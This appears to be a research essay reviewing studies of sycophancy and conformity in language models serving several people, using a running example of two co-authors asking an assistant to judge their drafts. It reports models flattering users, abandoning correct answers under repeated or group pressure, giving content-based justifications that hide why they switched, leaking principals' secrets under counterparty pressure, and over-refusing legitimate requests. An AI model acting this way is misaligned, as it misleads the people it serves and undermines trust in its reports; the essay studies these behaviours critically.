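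The result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings. A model that expects a private grader is still replying to a user's message in the usual chat format, so its features for an addressee may be just as active. Weakening those features also clearly reduced Gemma's validation but barely changed how often it gave up correct answers. Factual and social sycophancy may work differently. Shapira and colleagues found that setting 1,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's billions of weights to zero cut its rate of giving in to users on factual questions from 57.4% to 37.5%, but left its social sycophancy almost unchanged. If so, a second reader might affect how an assistant comforts Ruth without affecting what it tells her about facts, or the reverse.

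### Favour that moves from speaker to speaker

These experiments suggest that when the assistant answers Ruth, Daniel's opinion will carry less weight than hers because he is a third person, unless the assistant has reason to think he is an expert. When Daniel writes next, he becomes the addressee, and the experiment with John gives no reason to expect the assistant to defer to him less than it did to Ruth. The assistant might therefore lean towards Ruth when replying to her and towards Daniel when replying to him, in the same conversation. This is an inference, since the experiments involved only one user at a time.

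The small model of an answer pulled two ways can illustrate such a conversation. Suppose the two drafts are equally good, so the true rating is 0, but Ruth wants to hear 10 and Daniel wants to hear −10. The assistant's answer is a weighted average in which the truth has a weight of 1, the addressee's wish 2 and the other person's wish 1. Ruth would hear 6.67 if she were alone with the assistant. With Daniel in the conversation, she hears 2.5, and he hears −2.5 when he asks. Both replies are closer to the truth than private ones would be, but each still favours the person who asked.

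Several things could prevent this. The assistant's reply to Ruth stays in the conversation, and the model may keep later replies consistent with it. If the assistant answers both users at once, it has no single addressee to favour. Some products also merge several users' messages into one role, so the model may not detect that "I" now means Daniel instead of Ruth. If the assistant does switch from favouring one to favouring the other, both can see it, and Daniel can ask why it preferred Ruth's draft a minute ago.

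## Experiments in which several voices agree against the right answer

Two principals may also want the same wrong answer. If Ruth brings a friend who also hopes Ruth's draft will win, no one's wish offsets theirs, and the error grows in the small model of an answer pulled two ways. The closest experiments study conformity, the tendency to move towards an answer because several others have given it. In these experiments, the others are mostly scripted participants or other language models. The tested model has no duty to serve them, so the results apply to Ruth and her friend only by analogy.

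### Asch's experiment with a model as the volunteer

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch. In some rounds, they all named the same wrong line before the volunteer spoke, and volunteers repeated that answer in about a third of those rounds. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), three people giving the wrong answer were enough to produce the full effect.

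Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, put 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in the volunteer's place. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it was given the question again in a new conversation, below the answers of seven participants who had all chosen the same wrong letter and given no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the participants' letter. Across nine tasks, including line comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles, the rate averaged 13.3%. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest rate, at 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

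The models' average conformity rate is well below the human rate, but it depends on how hard the question is for the model. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. An assistant should therefore be harder to sway when it judges one draft clearly better than when it judges the drafts nearly equal. Telling the models to reason before answering halved their average conformity rate to 6.7%.

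Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* that frontier models conform too. They asked a model the same question many times and compared the spread of answers before and after it saw a manufactured consensus. This method suits the co-authors' case because a consensus could change how often a model prefers Ruth's draft without changing which draft it usually prefers.

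### How many voices, and whether they all agree

Asch's volunteers conformed about 32% of the time, but this fell to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues replaced some of their seven scripted participants with allies who answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions on which models still adopted the wrong answer.

| Correct participants out of seven | Models up to 4B | Models of 7B to 14B | Models of 27B or more |
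|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

One ally helped the large models slightly and the smaller ones not at all. Soffer and colleagues conclude that the smaller models drop a wrong answer once it is outnumbered. But much of the fall in wrong answers came with the third ally, when four of the seven participants were still wrong, so a sizeable minority can also help. If the same holds for principals, Daniel would do little to correct a small model when several people side with Ruth, and somewhat more to correct a large one.

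More voices do not always have more influence. In Ni and Zou (2026), *Silent Dissent*, when a single scripted peer stated a wrong answer, four models gave in at most 10% of the time. With three peers, they gave in 8 to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Google's Gemma 4 gave in 25% of the time with three peers but only 8% with five.

Those questions had right answers, but choosing between two drafts is partly a matter of taste. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models play thousands of listeners who chose among 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, each listener saw how many recommendations every song already had. Every model's recommendations shifted from those it made without seeing the counts. When the songs appeared in random order, the average shift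 was about nine times as large as in a similar experiment with people, though the people heard real music and chose what to download. Models that scored higher on a general capability index followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the most popular songs appeared first. Stronger assistants may therefore be less prone to this problem, but they are not immune to it.

### Who the voices belong to

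Soffer and colleagues also changed the labels on the seven participants. When the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and all seven participants in "Group Green", conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2%, although the groups were arbitrary. It rose to 16.4% when the participants were also in Group Blue, and to 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants. When they were labelled as human, it was 11.8%, not significantly different from the rate without labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may already treat unlabelled participants as human.

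Credentials had a larger effect. When the prompt said that the model and all seven participants held a safety credential, the models adopted the wrong answer 23.5% of the time. The rate rose to 35.8% when one of the seven gave the correct answer but lacked the credential, which made that participant seem like an outsider. If an assistant treated Daniel as an outsider to a group that included Ruth, his disagreement could likewise make it more likely to follow the group. Most of these identity effects disappeared when the models reasoned first, but Soffer and colleagues did not repeat the credential test with reasoning.

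Soffer and colleagues think this pattern is more likely to come from training text, which is full of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders, than from a trained tendency to please people. That tendency explains the pattern poorly because, as they point out, a model gains no approval by agreeing with another participant, and a tendency to please would not make it agree less with Group Green than with unlabelled strangers.

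### The same answers with no speakers

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, July 2026) presents the main objection to these experiments. A standard conformity prompt contains both a group of speakers and several repetitions of a wrong answer. Earlier tests had always varied the two together, so either could have caused the model to change its answer.

Hu and Qu therefore included a control that repeated the wrong answer without attributing it to any speaker. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets. Each model then saw six lines asserting the wrong answer it had ranked as most likely, and answered again in the same conversation. In the control, the lines read "The answer is B", under a heading that said only that the text had appeared before the final answer. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

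| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read carefully | 19.7 |
| Six wrong lines with no speaker | 66.5 |
| Six wrong lines from numbered people | 57.4 |
| Six wrong lines from named people in a chatty style | 66.8 |
| Six wrong lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

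Models abandoned 10.3% of answers when asked to look again. The expert panel raised that rate by 69 percentage points, and 56 of those points remained after Hu and Qu removed the speakers, so removing them eliminated only about a fifth of the panel's effect. When the speakers were numbered people instead of experts, removing them made the models give in more often to the same lines.

Six differently worded lines had almost the same effect (65.9%) as exact repetition, but the rate fell to 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that did not exist. A model could attribute the bare lines to the user, but it also abandoned 67.7% of its correct answers when the lines appeared in a "corrupted log" and 80.4% when they appeared in a retrieved reference. Hu and Qu conclude that models mostly treat the inserted text as evidence. Shapira and colleagues explain factual sycophancy in a similar way, and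 *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a matching result for a single user. It separated the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") from the answer the user proposed, and the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect on short factual questions.

On this account, Ruth's friend may add little influence by agreeing with her, because the claim is already in the conversation. In another test on two of the models, a single line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, compared with 67.2% for two different named speakers and 62.7% for six.

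Speakers still matter despite this strong objection, because repeated text cannot explain why the same seven letters had less influence when they came from Group Green. The effect without speakers may also be smaller outside multiple-choice tests. When Hu and Qu hid the options from two models, lines without a speaker overturned 75.4% of correct answers, only 26.5 points more than a plain request to double-check did.

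The size of the effect also depends heavily on the set-up. Hu and Qu's experiment and the one by Soffer and colleagues both included Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Six numbered people made these models abandon 49 to 78% of their correct answers in Hu and Qu's experiment, while seven participants swayed each model at most 16.9% of the time in the other. Hu and Qu's use of the most tempting wrong answer explains only a little of the gap, because using a randomly chosen wrong answer lowered the average for numbered people only from 57.4% to 48.7%. Neither experiment's rates are a good estimate of what a real assistant would do with two users.

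### What happens when the voices are split

Hu and Qu also ran a version in which three of the six lines gave the wrong answer and three gave the right one, which is closer to the case where Ruth and Daniel disagree. When the lines were attributed to numbered people, the models abandoned 36.5% of their correct answers, down from 57.4% when all six lines were wrong. When the lines had no speakers, the rate fell by a similar amount, from 66.5% to 44.3%.

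An opposing answer can therefore reduce errors even when the model has no one to disappoint. Daniel might help just by putting the other answer into the conversation, whether or not he reads the reply. In the version without speakers, though, almost all of the benefit came from the three Qwen models. Gemma abandoned correct answers more often when the lines were split (57.9%) than when they were all wrong (42.0%).

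A user could not easily tell from the reply that a model had switched to a wrong answer. Models gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92 after switching, about as high as the 0.90 they had given the correct one. Their initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change, even though Soffer and colleagues found more conformity on harder tasks. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify switches made when the inserted lines had no speakers, 95% of the explanations were based on the content of the question. Almost none mentioned that the model had reconsidered after seeing those lines.

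### What a model retains when it gives in

A person who goes along with a group may privately still disagree. Ni and Zou looked for something comparable inside four open models, using facts that require two steps. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", for example, a model must work out that the country is Spain and then that the capital is Madrid. Scripted peers say "Rome", and nobody mentions either Spain or Italy. If the model also says "Rome", its internal activity may show whether it is still working with Spain. (The models rarely gave in on capitals. Most of the cases concerned people's birthplaces and universities.)

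Ni and Zou read this activity with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates the state of a middle layer into words the model is poised to say. They measured how often the original middle step appeared among the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the original step appeared no more often than the unrelated entity. They also ran a version in which the model could not see its earlier answer.

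| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible (%) | Gave in, earlier answer hidden (%) | Score after giving in, visible | Score after giving in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8 | 89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39 | 73 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All four models still represented the original step towards the answer when their earlier answer was hidden, so they must have computed it again from the question while giving the peers' answer. In Llama, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a user's wrong opinion stopped a preference for the correct answer from forming. The two results are compatible because Ni and Zou looked for a step towards the answer, not the answer itself.

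Ni and Zou tested whether the retained step still mattered by strengthening its signal in models that had given in. At the best setting, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for the small Qwen model, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. The figures for the larger Qwen model were 19% and 9%, and the intervention had no useful effect on Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou caution that a represented premise is not a belief. On average, models that gave in also represented the step behind the peers' answer, so they were not simply hiding a settled opinion. Reading a model's internal state is also not yet a good way to recover its independent answer. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on internal signals was no more accurate after the first round than a vote based on their stated answers.

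The effect of hiding a model's earlier answer may be more useful in practice. Three of the four models resisted their peers better when they could see that answer, while Llama resisted better when it was hidden. An assistant that judged the drafts before hearing from Ruth and her friend, and could still see its verdict, might therefore hold to it more often. However, the peers in this test were not people the models were serving.

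### Six models discuss a user's claim

Unlike the experiments so far, *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) included a user. The user asserted a wrong answer to an exam question, and six Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters, each judged whether the user was correct. In the following rounds, each model received the others' latest verdicts and could change its own. The majority verdict after the last round was the group's answer.

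Discussion made the models agree with the user more. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, and because the user was always wrong, lower accuracy meant more agreement with the user. Kasprova and colleagues describe this as sycophancy spreading through the group and distinguish it from conformity to peers. The two are hard to separate in their results, because a model that switched sides after seeing its peers' verdicts could have been following either the peers or the user. The models also did not see their own previous verdicts, a condition that made most of the models in Ni and Zou's study give in more.

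Kasprova and colleagues then told each model how sycophantic its peers were. They had first tested each model alone, measuring how often it endorsed a user's wrong answer that it did not give when asked neutrally. The prompt labeled the peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" and explained that the more sycophantic ones were more likely to validate a user's mistake. The labels raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. The weakest model, Llama 3B, gained 22 points. On 15 new subjects, the same labels raised the majority's accuracy by 14 points. They also report on their conference poster that the group's sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8%.

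Part of this gain may have come from models becoming more suspicious of the user rather than better at judging their peers. A model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, and the text explaining the labels referred to the user's "incorrect stance". Random labels also generally reduced sycophancy, though by less than the real ones. The ranking itself therefore seems to have helped, but measuring how much would require a test in which the user was sometimes right.

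The six models all served one user, and none had a stake in the answer. Ruth and her friend do, so the equivalent for them would be to tell the assistant who wrote each draft and who is friends with whom. The assistant might then discount their praise, or it might use the information to decide whom to flatter.

### Agreeable and contrary debaters

If agreement among models spreads errors, a more argumentative group might do better. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* by varying the instructions given to debating models. The instructions had eight levels, ranging from a "peacemaker" who puts harmony above accuracy to a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree. They used Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on questions of general knowledge and common sense.

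The worst combinations usually consisted of agreeable debaters. Two Qwen models scored lowest on the common-sense questions when both were peacemakers, at 82.0%, against 83.9% for the best combination. When Qwen debated Llama, scores ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and the best result came from two troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two roles, which did best in some of their other settings. But the differences are small, and they come from picking the best and worst of 45 or 81 combinations. Even the best of these pairs did worse than one Qwen model answering alone, which scored 85.5%.

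Adding a judge helped more than adjusting the debaters' characters. When a third model read the debate between Qwen and Llama and had to choose one of their answers, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 86.5%. Telling the judge to be more agreeable or more contrary made little difference. An assistant asked to decide between Ruth's and Daniel's drafts is more like this judge than like a debater, which gives the claim some support. But the judge did not have to please either side, and it could not avoid a verdict by saying that both had merits.

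Debates between models are also a poor guide to how people would behave in a shared conversation. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with similar chats among three models. The models followed majorities more often, settled on an answer earlier and shared less of what only one member had noticed. Among people who started with the right answer, 19.6% ended with a wrong one. In groups whose members were all the same model, the figure ranged from 12.2% for gpt-oss-20b to 78.7% for Qwen3 4B. Daniel would probably defend his draft longer than a model playing his part, so an assistant serving real people would hear the opposing view more often than these debates suggest.

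### From invented peers to principals

The finding most likely to carry over to principals is that text influences a model's answer. In a shared conversation, the model receives Ruth's and her friend's messages as text in the same context, and nothing in Hu and Qu's results suggests that the text would lose its effect because real people wrote it. The greater risk on hard questions and the benefit of reasoning first should carry over for the same reason. The preference for fellow AIs has no obvious counterpart when every principal is human, and the speed at which models reach agreement is weak evidence about people.

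Conformity rates also don't measure whether an assistant defers more to people it has a duty to serve. Since models tend to defer more to a user's opinion than to a third person's, two users who agree might sway an assistant more than two invented participants do. To test this, a researcher could show the assistant the same praise for Ruth's draft attributed to two users, to two strangers, or to no one. If all three versions had the same effect, the assistant would be giving text too much weight rather than flattering anyone.

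## Shared assistants at work: conflicting instructions, rank and loyalty

An assistant at work may take instructions from a whole team, but the model behind it usually receives the team's messages as though one person had written them. Chat formats sort messages by role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Everyone on the team shares the user role, so the product has to merge their messages and label each with the sender's name.

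Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, compare three formats:

| Format | Roles | Where Ruth's and Daniel's messages go |
|---|---|---|
| Single user | system, user, assistant | Only one of them can write |
| Several users, merged | system, user, assistant | Both go into the user role, with name labels |
| Several users, native | system, user A, user B, assistant | Each has a separate role |

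None of the interfaces they tested offered the third format, so they used the second and tried three kinds of label: "says", a colon after the name, and XML tags. The label made little difference to how well models kept information confidential.

A name label is ordinary text, and models get little practice using it because their training mostly involves one user at a time and reduces what people want to a single score. Yang and colleagues argue that models therefore have no explicit way to represent a trade-off between two users.

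### What Muses-Bench measures

To see how models cope, Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of simulated workplace tasks, and ran 26 models on it. They describe the assistant's problem as choosing the action a that maximises

Σ wᵢUᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), with a restricted to a permitted set F

where Uᵢ is how well the action serves user i, Cᵢ is that user's private information, pᵢ is their level of authority and wᵢ is the weight the assistant should give them. Two rules limit F. The assistant may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting senior one, and it may not reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise.

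This formula gives accuracy no weight of its own, unlike the simple model of an answer pulled two ways, so accuracy counts only to the extent that some user wants it.

The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Instruction following.** Several people send requests at once. A chief executive might order a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The assistant has to pick the requests that should stand and carry them out. Each request comes with requirements that a program can check, such as a report of under 100 words.
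- **Access control.** The assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database. It should answer the HR director and refuse the engineer, who may apply pressure, claim false authorisation or play a role.
- **Meeting coordination.** The assistant has to find a time that suits everybody who must attend, although some people reveal when they are free only if asked.

Nearly every model carried out instructions correctly less often when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, and GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell much further, from 86% to 62%.

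The conflict between instructions may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues reran both kinds of scenario on four older models with only one user present. In the conflicting scenarios, this was a user with the highest authority. The table shows the percentage of instructions the models carried out correctly.

| Model | Compatible, everyone present | Compatible, one user | Conflicting, everyone present | Conflicting, one user |
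|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B did better on the conflicting scenarios when the other users were removed, so the rival requests had evidently interfered with their performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still did much worse on these scenarios without the other users, which suggests that the scenarios also contained harder instructions. These harder instructions may be why the newer models lost points.

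None of this measures flattery. The first task defines the correct response as following the highest-ranking person, so an assistant that fawned on the chief executive could score full marks. Yang and colleagues suggest that models without a rule for settling conflicts may favour "assertive wording, frequent roles, or superficially dominant narratives", but they did not test this. A researcher could test it by having Ruth and Daniel swap tones, so that the confident message argued first for one draft and then for the other.

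One of their checks bears on deference to rank. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, often an intern, and explained in the prompt that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 percentage points, which suggests that it relied partly on seniority even when the instructions told it not to.

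### Holding firm when others are present

The access-control task comes closer to testing whether additional principals make an assistant harder to sway. Yang and colleagues repeated the same conversations without the other users, leaving the person seeking access alone with the assistant. This table gives scores out of 100. The first two figures are for keeping information from unauthorised people, and the last two are for serving authorised ones.

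| Model | Kept private, others present | Kept private, alone | Served, others present | Served, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |

Three of the four models were better at resisting an unauthorised person when other users were present, as we would expect if a second principal reduces sycophancy. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaked more. Yang and colleagues think that the legitimate users kept the policy in view. But all four models also served authorised people less well when others were present. GPT-5.2 had a perfect record of resisting unauthorised people but scored only 60.3 for helping those entitled to an answer, so much of its firmness was general caution.

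Disclosing a salary figure also differs from telling Daniel that his draft is good, because the person asking wants a fact, not approval. In both cases, though, the assistant may be giving in to someone who keeps pushing. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

### Taking the ranking out of the model's hands

If models apply rules about rank and access unreliably, ordinary software could enforce them. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, propose a governance layer that works in four steps:

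1. A gatekeeper looks up what each user may see, before any model runs.
2. A mediator works out whose requests take precedence and whether to grant or refuse each one.
3. A separate copy of the model writes to each user, with only that user's messages and the information the policy allows.
4. A checker inspects each reply. It replaces a reply that contains a forbidden term with a refusal, and sends back a reply that breaks a formatting instruction for another attempt.

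With the layer in place, all four models tested scored perfectly on privacy in Muses-Bench scenarios. The DeepSeek model's score for serving authorised users rose from 0.60 to 0.99. When instructions conflicted, accuracy rose from 87% to 97% for DeepSeek and from 31% to 78% for the GPT model, the weakest of the four.

The perfect privacy score follows from the design. The checker blocks replies that contain listed terms, and the benchmark counts leaks by looking for the same terms, so a paraphrase could pass both. The retries also use the same kind of checks that produce the accuracy score, but they account for only a small part of the improvement in accuracy. On compatible instructions, the GPT model scored 42% without the layer, 83% with it before any retries, and 91% after them, so most of the gain came from dividing up the work.

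Dividing up the work can make the replies less honest, because Ruth and Daniel would each hear from a different copy of the model and might not see what the other was told. Assistants that hear each side of a quarrel separately often tell both that they did nothing wrong. A governance layer can therefore protect confidential information but also remove the shared reply that might have limited flattery. The mediator could avoid this by getting one verdict on the drafts, without names, and having both copies report it.

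### How developers rank principals

OpenAI's chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules first, then developers (who build products on its models), then users. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

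This ranking cannot settle a disagreement between Ruth and Daniel, because authority depends on a message's role and they share the same role. In the 2025 version, when instructions at the same level conflicted, one in a later message replaced an earlier one. That makes sense for one user who has changed their mind. Applied literally to two users, it favors whoever writes last, so if Ruth asks the assistant to use her opening and Daniel then asks for his, the assistant uses Daniel's. If the product merges both requests into one message, the rule doesn't apply.

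OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Two equal users with opposite wishes could easily create such a situation. The revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which covers flattery of any principal.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets an operator tell Claude how to prioritise different users and how much authority each has. For example, one user might be in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources, as in a human organisation. The constitution also lets an operator restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against their interests.

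Dividing authority by subject suits Ruth and Daniel better than ranking one above the other. The assistant could follow Ruth on the article's structure and Daniel on its length. But authority, whether divided by subject or based on rank, doesn't make a draft better.

### When the operator's interest bends the answer

An answer can depart from the independent answer by favouring the operator, though this isn't flattery in the ordinary sense. Suppose the assistant that Ruth and Daniel use is run by a publisher that also sells editing. The publisher would gain if the assistant told both of them that their drafts needed professional editing. A researcher could detect this bias by comparing the assistant's verdicts with and without the publisher's instructions in the prompt.

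An operator that earns money from returning customers can also want its assistant to flatter users. In the *Science* experiments on quarrels, people said they were more likely to return to a flattering assistant. When the operator and the user want the same false answer, serving both does not make the assistant less sycophantic.

If the operator wants something the user would object to, the user can't easily see the operator's influence. The 2025 Model Spec notes that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages" and that their goals may differ from the developer's. Listeners in the cheap-talk model can allow for the speaker's bias because they know about it, but Ruth doesn't know about the bias in her assistant's answers.

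OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does them no good. For other companies, the 2025 version relies partly on competition. It gives developers broad latitude in the belief that those who restrict users too heavily will lose out in an open market. Competition may discourage restrictions that users notice, such as refusals, but it is a weaker check on slanted advice and may even reward flattery, because customers like being flattered.

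### Agents that speak for someone who is absent

Some assistants also deal with counterparties on a principal's behalf, for example by negotiating a bill or answering a salesperson. The principal is usually absent from these conversations, so an assistant that habitually pleases whoever is speaking would be disloyal to the principal.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in such conversations. In one, a woman selling a car for $15,000 tells the agent that she would accept $12,000 but that it must not reveal this limit or her eagerness to sell. The agent can fail her by naming the limit (leakage), accepting less because the buyer threatens to leave (capitulation), or mentioning that she is keen to sell (posture). Other conversations test whether the agent puts secrets into documents it drafts and whether it protects third parties, such as a witness to misconduct.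 A final group contains only harmless requests, so that an agent can't succeed by refusing everything.

Nine models each failed in at most 19.5% of runs. Li and Shi call them selective because they usually refused the counterparty's improper requests while carrying out the principal's proper ones. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75% of runs, and GLM-4.6 fell in between. These totals include unnecessary refusals, so they overstate how often agents gave in to the counterparty. The table lists the main types of failure separately, as percentages of runs.

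| Models and test items | Failed to carry out a legitimate request | Revealed a withheld fact | Revealed a private limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, original items | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Selective, new items | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Over-refusing, original items | 67 | 3 | 0 |
| Over-refusing, new items | 82 | 1 | 0 |

Agents that generally did their job therefore revealed something they should have kept secret in 12% of runs, or 18% on the new items. Li and Shi drew the original items from a set that deliberately included many harmless requests, but they balanced the new set across the types of failure. The new items therefore gave agents more chances to leak, which probably explains part of the increase. The percentages also combine runs with and without instructions to be loyal. Li and Shi don't report a separate rate for capitulation, which means conceding a position under pressure, so these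 figures measure only how often agents revealed secrets.

Li and Shi describe capitulation as "adversarial sycophancy" and trace both capitulation and sycophancy to a habit of deferring to the current speaker, learned in preference training. Their experiment measures the behaviour but not its cause, and an agent could also reveal a secret because it misjudged what counted as secret.

Explicit loyalty instructions had mixed results. Li and Shi gave the agent seven rules, including to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger and to decline without listing what it was withholding. In a single round of testing, failures by Qwen3-32B fell from 25% to 12%, but several other selective models did no better or slightly worse. Agents also began to treat their own principal as the stranger, and refused the principal's reasonable requests in 9 of 12 test cases. Adding a line to each message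 that said whether the reader was the principal or a third party reduced these refusals to 3 of 12. Part of the problem, then, was that the agent lost track of whom it was talking to, which a separate role for each person might help prevent.

No version that Li and Shi tested combined few leaks with few unnecessary refusals. They call this a structural limit, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one benchmark and a handful of methods. They also cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Opus 4.8, trained without this material, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Training an assistant to resist other parties on its principal's behalf may therefore make it less truthful.

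### Whether rank removes flattery or moves it upwards

A strict ranking can cancel the benefit of a second principal. In the small model with a true rating of 0, the assistant would tell Daniel −5 if he were alone. Ruth's wish is equal and opposite, so including it brings the answer back to 0. If the assistant gives her wish no weight because Daniel outranks her, the answer returns to −5, and he gets the same flattery as he would in private, even though she can read the reply.

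Ranking the principals can also reduce sycophancy, because the assistant can then disagree with someone and still follow their decision. If everyone knows that Daniel has the final say, the assistant can tell him that Ruth's draft is better and use his anyway. It doesn't have to call his draft better to justify obeying him. Mowshowitz similarly reads OpenAI's revised text to mean that the model should warn people about a bad choice but leave the choice to them.

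Which effect is stronger depends on whether models can obey someone without also agreeing with them, and there is reason to doubt that they can. Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on job titles, which shows that rank can influence a model beyond the authority assigned to that rank, although only one of four models did this and the task concerned instructions, not opinions. Newer models also give more weight to a credible source than to an ordinary user, and they may treat a senior title as a sign of expertise. On present evidence, ranking the principals seems more likely to redirect sycophancy towards the highest-ranked ones than to remove it.

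Neither Muses-Bench nor Li and Shi's tests include tasks in which an assistant judges the work of people of different rank. A researcher could take pairs of drafts on which the model's independent verdict is known, present one author as the head of department and the other as an intern, and then swap the titles. Any change in the verdict would show how much rank matters. Making the senior author the head of a field unrelated to writing would help distinguish deference from a reasonable guess about skill. The researcher could then add a sentence to the prompt saying that the senior author decides which draft to use but wants an honest comparison. If the model returned to its independent verdict, limiting the senior author's authority to the decision would be enough to prevent the deference. If it still favoured the senior author, it would be treating authority over the choice as evidence of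 the drafts' quality.

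## Assistants that hear everyone at once: ChatGPT group chats and AI mediators

For about eight months, people could start ChatGPT group chats that closely matched the co-authors' case, where several people with no formal rank wrote to the same assistant and all of them read its replies. Researchers have also built AI mediators that talk to both parties in a dispute. Both setups are closer to the situation in the claim than the experiments with invented peers, but neither has provided a direct test of it.

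### The group chat feature

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot on November 13 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, OpenAI began extending the feature worldwide to logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Members could invite up to twenty people with a link. Most of the suggested uses were practical, such as planning a trip or designing a garden. OpenAI also suggested settling a friendly debate with ChatGPT as "an impartial referee", but offered no evidence that it was impartial in that role.

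According to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*, most users at the time preferred to talk to AI one-to-one. Continua already offered a similar bot that people could add to their existing text-message groups or Discord chats. Its founder, David Petrou, complained that friends making plans would each consult ChatGPT alone and then compare their "dueling ChatGPT responses".

OpenAI announced in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that users could no longer create or join groups from July 9, 2026, and that existing groups would later become read-only. It said it wanted to simplify ChatGPT and would apply what it had learned to other ways of collaborating. This explanation has nothing to do with flattery or fairness, so the closure is weak evidence about how well the assistant served people who disagreed.

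### Whom the assistant answered, and when

Everyone in the group could read every reply, but ChatGPT treated each one as a response to one person. The reply counted against that person's usage limit and came from a model their plan allowed. If Ruth paid for ChatGPT and Daniel didn't, they could have received answers from different models in the same conversation. Models vary widely in how sycophantic they are, so a difference between the two replies might have been due to their subscriptions rather than to what each of them wanted to hear.

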